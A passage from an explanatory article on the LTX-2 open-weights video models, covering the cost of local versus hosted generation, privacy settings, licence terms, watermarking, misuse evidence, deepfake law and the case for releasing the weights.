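|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 Fast | $0.15 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | $0.45 | $0.65 | $1.50 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | $0.60 | $0.85 | $1.95 |

These prices have gone up. An older version of LTX's *Pricing*, which still included the first LTX-2, listed LTX-2.3 Fast at $0.04 per second for 1080p, compared with $0.06 now. The Pro version rose from $0.06 to $0.08. Card owners are protected from such increases and from the removal of old models.

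### How many clips pay for a card

Buying hardware for LTX pays off after this many clips:

break-even clips = hardware cost ÷ (hosted price per clip − electricity per clip)

The hardware cost should include only what the buyer spends because of LTX, minus any resale value. For people who already own a suitable gaming PC, this cost is zero, and local generation is cheaper from the first clip.

For everyone else, the card's current price matters most. Loremotion's 2026 guide lists $2,400 for a new RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999 in January 2025, $2,200 for an RTX 4090, and $750 for a used RTX 3090. Prices can change quickly during a memory shortage, so the table is based on the amount spent, and includes $4,000 for a much more expensive card or a nearly complete PC. It assumes one cent of electricity per clip and no resale value.

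| Spent on hardware | Against LTX-2.3 Fast, $0.30 | Against LTX-2.5 Fast, $0.65 | Against LTX-2.5 Pro, $0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1,030 clips | 470 clips | 360 clips |
| $750 | 2,590 clips | 1,170 clips | 890 clips |
| $2,400 | 8,280 clips | 3,750 clips | 2,860 clips |
| $4,000 | 13,790 clips | 6,250 clips | 4,760 clips |

To pay for itself over three years, a $2,400 card has to make between three and eight five-second 1080p clips a day, depending on which hosted model it replaces. The card can easily do this, since even the upper total of 8,280 clips takes only about 140 hours at 61 seconds each. Most hobbyists are more likely to be limited by ideas than by computing time, and the hosted service is cheaper for someone who makes a few clips a week.

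Speed barely affects how many clips a card must generate to break even, because electricity is a small part of the cost. A used RTX 3090 takes three times as long per clip as an RTX 5090 but breaks even after less than a third as many clips. The faster card makes financial sense mainly for people who would otherwise spend a lot of time waiting.

At 4K, local generation pays off sooner. Upscaling a 1080p clip with NVIDIA's upscaler adds well under a cent of electricity, while LTX charges $1.50 for five seconds of 4K video from LTX-2.5 Fast. A $2,400 card would break even after about 1,600 clips. However, the upscaled clip may contain less detail than LTX's 4K video. LTX's own 4K upscaling is a fairer comparison, and it costs $0.30 per second, or $1.50 for five seconds, on top of the price of generating the clip.

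Renting a GPU by the hour avoids the need to buy a card. Loremotion lists a generation time of 28 seconds for its 720p test clip on an A100 data-center card. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about 1.6 cents per clip. The user also pays for the time spent downloading tens of gigabytes of model files and adjusting settings, so renting suits a long batch better than a single clip.

### The memory shortage

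ComfyUI wrote in January 2026 that RAM prices had been "skyrocketing" for a couple of months. The main cause is demand from AI data centers, which has led memory makers to shift production away from chips for ordinary PCs.

The memory shortage affects local video generation in two ways. Graphics cards have their own memory chips, so higher chip prices can make cards with a lot of VRAM more expensive. Cards with less VRAM need more system RAM instead. *LTX 2.3 RTX5060Ti*, a workflow for a 16 GB card, requires at least 64 GB of system RAM and uses 36 to 40 GB while running. Someone with a 32 GB PC would have to buy more RAM to run it.

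Each extra $100 spent on a card or RAM raises the break-even point by about 340 clips against LTX-2.3 Fast, or 160 against LTX-2.5 Fast. A cheap card that needs a RAM upgrade can therefore lose much of its price advantage. Higher market prices also raise resale values, which offsets part of the cost for anyone who plans to sell the card later.

### Failed attempts and waiting time

Failed clips raise the cost of each usable one. codeshrew tried 12 prompts on LTX-2 at 1080p and got convincing results mainly from calm scenes, such as dew on a spider web. A clip of a bear catching a salmon failed because the two animals moved independently, and an astronaut looked like a plastic figure on a string. The sound was poor in every clip.

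Poor settings and prompts also waste attempts. When codeshrew raised guidance on the distilled model from 1 to 4, the colors became unusable. Increasing refinement from 3 steps to 5 produced backwards heads. Prompts with photography terms such as "shot on 35mm film" gave a still picture with a slow pan, while descriptions of events unfolding over time gave real movement. LTX-2.5 still takes practice. A user who praised it in *LTX 2.5 Just Changed Local AI Video Forever!* warned others to be ready to "invest a ton of time".

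If one clip in four is good enough to keep, each usable clip costs about $2.60 with LTX-2.5 Fast, or one to three cents in electricity when generated locally. A $2,400 card still breaks even after 3,750 clips, about 940 of them usable. This assumes that hosted and local models produce usable clips at the same rate. If a hosted Pro model needs fewer attempts than a distilled model at home, the card takes longer to pay for itself.

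Waiting can cost more than either. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour and does nothing else during generation, four attempts cost about $2 in time on an RTX 5090 and $6.60 on the cheaper RTX 3090. The hosted service would cost about $3.40 in fees and time together, even if a five-second clip took as long as LTX's ten-second one.

Drafting at 720p roughly halves the wait on that card. Queuing many prompts and letting them run unattended avoids most of that wait, and codeshrew averaged about three minutes per video that way. ComfyUI keeps a model loaded between jobs that use it, so finishing all the still images before starting the videos saves time. Each switch between models added 3 to 13 minutes for codeshrew.

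## Privacy, licence terms and misuse

Once its files are downloaded, LTX-2 can make clips on a PC with no internet connection, because the text encoder, the main network and the decoders all run locally. But some programs that run LTX-2 have settings that can send prompts or pictures to outside servers, and LTX has recommended one of these settings to users of its own app.

### What leaves the machine

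Lightricks requires users to log in to Hugging Face, share their contact information and agree to receive offers, including targeted ads, before they can download the official LTX-2.5 files. They can unsubscribe later. The company therefore learns who downloaded the weights, but not what they make with them.

| Program | Steps that can send prompts or pictures out | How to keep everything local |
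|---|---|---|
| ComfyUI | paid nodes for hosted models; an optional LTX node that encodes the prompt online | use only nodes that run on the PC |
| LTX Desktop | text encoding, hosted generation, image generation, prompt suggestions | install the Local Text Encoder and generate locally |
| Lightricks' Python code | none in the standard commands | nothing to change after the download |

ComfyUI's paid nodes need a login and credits, so few people will run one by accident. The LTX encoding node is easier to overlook because the rest of the workflow still runs on the user's card. ComfyUI also writes the whole workflow, including the prompt, into the files it saves unless the user turns this off, so a client who is sent a clip may also receive the prompt.

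In LTX Desktop, privacy depends mostly on the text encoder. In its help page for earlier versions, LTX recommended encoding prompts on its own servers, even for people who generated the video locally. The service is free and speeds up generation. The alternative, the Local Text Encoder, is an extra download that uses more VRAM and disk space.

Encoding should need only the text, so source footage can stay on the PC. But a prompt for an unreleased film can reveal the plot or a line of dialogue. When LTX Desktop came out in March 2026, GamesBeat repeated the company's promise of "no data leaving your machine", which was true only for people who used the local encoder. For version 1.3.0, LTX promises more specifically that footage, prompts and outputs stay on the machine "with local generation and the Local Text Encoder".

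Earlier versions of the app offered only hosted generation on cards with less than 16 GB of VRAM. Users could tell because they had to enter an API key (an access code for LTX's online service) and the model menu marked hosted options with "(API)". Version 1.3.0 raised the minimum for local generation to 24 GB. Installed copies check GitHub for updates and apply them when the user quits. Someone with a 16 GB RTX 5080 who made clips locally in the summer could therefore find only hosted generation available after an update. They could still generate clips locally with ComfyUI.

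Two optional features can send data to other companies. According to the app's documentation, LTX may send a user's prompt and frames to Google's Gemini for prompt suggestions, and it sends some image requests to the fal.ai service. Both features need a separate API key.

LTX collects anonymous usage data by default. LTX's *Telemetry* says this data excludes prompts, generated content, file paths and location. Users can opt out during setup in version 1.3.0, or afterwards in the settings.

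### Farbman's case for local production

In *The case for moving creative production AI to the edge* (TechRadar, July 2026), Farbman argues that language models suit the cloud because they draw on broad, current knowledge. Video production often starts from material a company already holds, such as footage, brand assets and unreleased work, so he would run the model close to that material. Teams also make dozens of variations, which makes hosted fees hard to predict. He still expects companies to use the cloud for sudden demand and for the most advanced models.

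The privacy argument for running LTX-2 locally is sound if the whole setup is local. Customers of a hosted service have to trust any promise to delete their uploads, whereas a fully local setup uploads nothing. LTX calls this an "architecture-level guarantee".

The guarantee covers the model, whose weights are only numbers and can't send data anywhere, but not all the software used with it. ComfyUI add-ons are programs with access to the user's files. In June 2024, users discovered that an add-on called ComfyUI_LLMVISION was stealing passwords and card details from browsers. A studio with sensitive material can disconnect the PC from the internet after setup, and LTX supports offline use for business customers.

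Farbman's company sells licences to the businesses he is addressing, and some of its other claims are overstated. LTX describes LTX-2.5 as the only open-weights video model that companies can host themselves, although Wan 2.2 and MiniMax H3 also have downloadable weights. In *Official AI Information* (2026), LTX advertises that it routes no data through China, but neither does a Chinese model running offline on the user's own PC.

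### Who needs a paid licence

Lightricks' *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (5 January 2026) lets individuals and smaller organizations use, modify and share the model for free, including commercially. Organizations with annual revenue of at least $10 million need a paid licence. Lightricks attached the same agreement to LTX-2.3.

The threshold applies to an organization's total revenue, not just what it earns from LTX clips. Lightricks also adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so a studio with $3 million in revenue has to pay if it belongs to a $50 million group. Control originally meant owning more than half of a company. *Update LICENSE* later changed this to half or more, which includes joint ventures with two equal owners.

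LTX's information page sometimes gives the threshold as "$10M ARR", which can mislead. ARR, or annual recurring revenue, normally counts only subscriptions and similar contracts. An advertising agency that earns $15 million from one-off projects might have almost no recurring revenue, but it would be well over the limit in the licence, which is the binding text.

It is less clear how the rule applies to public institutions. In *Clarification on LTX-2 Community License applicability to a public university*, someone at a Japanese university asked whether it covers a research project that runs entirely on local machines. The January agreement has no exemption for research or nonprofit bodies, but its term for the paid version is "commercial use license", which suggests Lightricks had businesses in mind.

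A company that uses the model commercially without paying owes the missed fees plus damages of twice that amount.

LTX offers paid licences at a fixed price or a price per generation, including for customers who run the model on their own hardware. Large companies can avoid the model licence by using the hosted API, where LTX charges customers of any size per generation. Those that want to keep their footage in-house have to negotiate a contract first.

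### Use restrictions and fine-tuned versions

Some limits apply regardless of revenue. A company needs a separate licence if its product competes directly with one of Lightricks' products. An attachment to the Lightricks agreement also bans 20 kinds of use, including harming minors, impersonating people without their consent, giving medical advice and military work.

Other terms affect ordinary hobbyists. Users must state clearly that a clip is machine-generated wherever they post it. They also may not use LTX-2 to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", and "disparage" is broad enough to cover a lot of political satire.

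Lightricks claims no ownership of the clips LTX-2 generates, but its licence terms cover derivatives of the model. These include a LoRA trained on someone's own photographs and a separate model trained on LTX-2's clips to perform similarly. Users can keep derivatives to themselves. If they share them, they have to use the same licence, include a copy of it and pass on its restrictions.

This rule affected Scenema AI, which extracted an audio model from LTX-2.3. The project appeared under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. After a user objected in *How is this MIT licensed?*, Scenema AI clarified that MIT covered only its code and that the weights remained under Lightricks' terms.

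Lightricks can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person then has to delete every copy. The licence also ends automatically for anyone who claims in a lawsuit that the model or its output infringes their rights, so a filmmaker who believes Lightricks trained on their work can't sue over it and keep using LTX-2.

Under section 6 of the January licence text, Lightricks may restrict use remotely, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The company could enforce this through an app that updates itself, but not on an offline PC running the weights in ComfyUI.

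### What changed in August

LTX-2.5 has a new agreement, the LTX-2.x Community License, dated 11 August 2026. The $10 million threshold and the use restrictions remain, but at least three things are different:

- **Watermarking.** *LTX-2.5 render subset* notes that section 6 now contains a duty "around watermarking and provenance" that passes to anyone who receives the weights. Provenance here means a record of how a clip was made.
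- **Fine-tuned versions.** On the model card, Lightricks warns that transferring a fine-tuned model "may require a paid license". The January agreement let people below the threshold share one free of charge under the same terms.
- **Large organizations.** The January text required them to pay "in order to use" the model. *LTX-2.5 render subset* describes the new rule as covering "any commercial use", which could help the Japanese university if Lightricks accepts that its research isn't commercial.

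LTX advertises the new terms as "cleaner, more permissive licensing" because LTX-2.5 depends less on restrictive third-party components. This may refer to the text encoder. Google released Gemma 3 under its own terms, with a list of prohibited uses, and Gemma 4 under the much looser Apache 2.0 licence. However, Lightricks' note about transfers suggests the new terms are less permissive for someone who wants to sell a fine-tuned model.

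Neither agreement makes LTX-2 open source in the usual sense. LTX uses the term to mean that anyone can download and modify the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, also requires that a licence not exclude any group of people or field of work. The revenue threshold and the ban on military use both violate that requirement. Lightricks more accurately named one version of its terms the *LTX-2 Open Weights License 0.X* (2026). ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classifies the community agreement as "Proprietary Free". LTX Desktop's code is open source, since LTX publishes it under Apache 2.0.

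### Which safeguards remain on a home PC

A hosted service can reject a prompt or an uploaded photograph before generation, then check the finished frames and sound before the user receives them. It can also add a watermark on its own server, keep logs that link a clip to an account, and ban the account. LTX (2026) has a contract with each customer of its hosted API, so it can hold that customer responsible.

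These controls work only if the company is willing to use them. In January 2026, regulators in several countries investigated xAI after people used its hosted chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized pictures of real women and children.

Most controls on misuse are absent when the model runs on a home PC, because the user can remove a filter from open code and there is no account to ban or log to search. A developer can still leave explicit material out of the training data, which makes the model worse at producing it. But users can later train a LoRA to add that material or a real person's likeness.

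The remaining safeguards against misuse are mostly outside the model: criminal law, the licence, and moderation on the sites where people post clips. The licence is most effective at restraining those who publish under their own names, such as Scenema AI, but does little to stop someone who makes abusive clips in private.

Lightricks warns on the LTX-2.5 model card that the model may amplify social biases and produce "inappropriate or offensive" content. These warnings are about unintended output. The card doesn't discuss deliberate misuse such as deepfakes or mention a content filter, and only the licence addresses impersonation.

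### Do the clips carry a watermark?

Locally made clips probably have no watermark. The LTX-2.5 model card doesn't mention one, and its sample code writes the decoder's frames straight to an MP4 file. LTX advertised the LTX-2.3 version of LTX Desktop as having "no watermarks", though it probably meant visible logos. The decoder's weights could still add a hidden watermark, but it would help identify clips only if someone published a way to detect it.

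The August licence doesn't solve the technical problem, because a user who holds the weights can defeat each of the usual methods:

- **Metadata** is information stored in the file next to the picture. C2PA, the main industry standard, adds a digital signature so that others can check it. The record disappears if someone re-encodes the clip without it, and many websites remove metadata on upload.
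- **A watermark added after decoding** changes the pixels slightly and can survive some compression. With open code, the user can delete the step that adds it.
- **A watermark trained into the decoder** needs no extra step, so it is harder to remove. But LTX-2.5 comes with two interchangeable decoders, and users can retrain either one or replace it.

Google adds its SynthID watermark to Veo clips before they leave its servers, so users never have access to an unmarked original. They can still try to damage the watermark.

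### Evidence of misuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The count covers all AI tools, so it doesn't show how many of the videos came from open models or whether any came from LTX. In 2025, the charity's analysts said offenders appeared to be fine-tuning freely available video models on real abuse material. Offenders can't fine-tune a model that exists only on its owner's servers unless the owner offers fine-tuning.

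*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable image models fine-tuned to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures. LTX-2 uses LoRAs too, and it generates speech that matches lip movements, so a similar collection of video models could be more convincing.

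### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic video and sound in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The rule's start date was 2 August 2026, nine days before LTX-2.5 came out. The Act exempts some open-source systems from other duties but not from this one. The duty falls on providers of complete systems, so it fairly clearly applies to LTX for LTX Desktop, because LTX supplies the whole program. It is less clear who must add the mark when a user runs the weights in ComfyUI.

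People who publish deepfakes have a separate duty under the Act to disclose them, with lighter rules for art and satire. The duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist who makes a birthday video of a friend doesn't have to label it. An agency that puts a realistic fake of an actor in an advertisement must disclose that it is fake.

The main US federal law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers clips made on a home PC as well as those made with a hosted service, but it doesn't require watermarks.

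California's AI Transparency Act, which also had a start date of 2 August 2026, goes further. It requires developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks and to make licensees keep the marking function in place. The watermarking duty in the LTX-2.5 licence, which recipients have to pass on, may be a response to rules like these. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars sites that host model files from knowingly offering systems that don't embed the marks. That could affect Hugging Face, where most people get LTX-2.

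### Was it right to release the weights?

In its release post, LTX argued that open weights let researchers try new designs and let developers adapt the model to needs the company hadn't planned for. Outsiders have done this by building the smaller 4-bit versions, measuring the memory use and timing the model on cards that Lightricks never tested. Users also keep access to versions that LTX drops from its online service. The company benefits too, and on its information page it calls the open model "the top of the funnel" for its paid licences.

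The main argument against releasing LTX-2's weights is that nobody can undo it. If a hosted model turns out to be good at impersonating people, its owner can add a filter the same day. Lightricks can publish a safer version of LTX-2, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

How much harm a release adds depends on what people could already download. When LTX-2 came out in January 2026, few open models could generate video and speech together, so it gave abusers a fairly new capability. By August, MiniMax H3 was available and rated well above LTX-2.5 in blind voting. Keeping LTX-2.5 closed would have done little to stop a determined abuser but would have taken local generation away from everyone else.

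Clips should still be marked. Lightricks could build a watermark into its official decoders, turn it on by default in LTX Desktop and publish a detector. Skilled users could remove the watermark, but most people never change default settings, so their clips would remain identifiable after spreading online.
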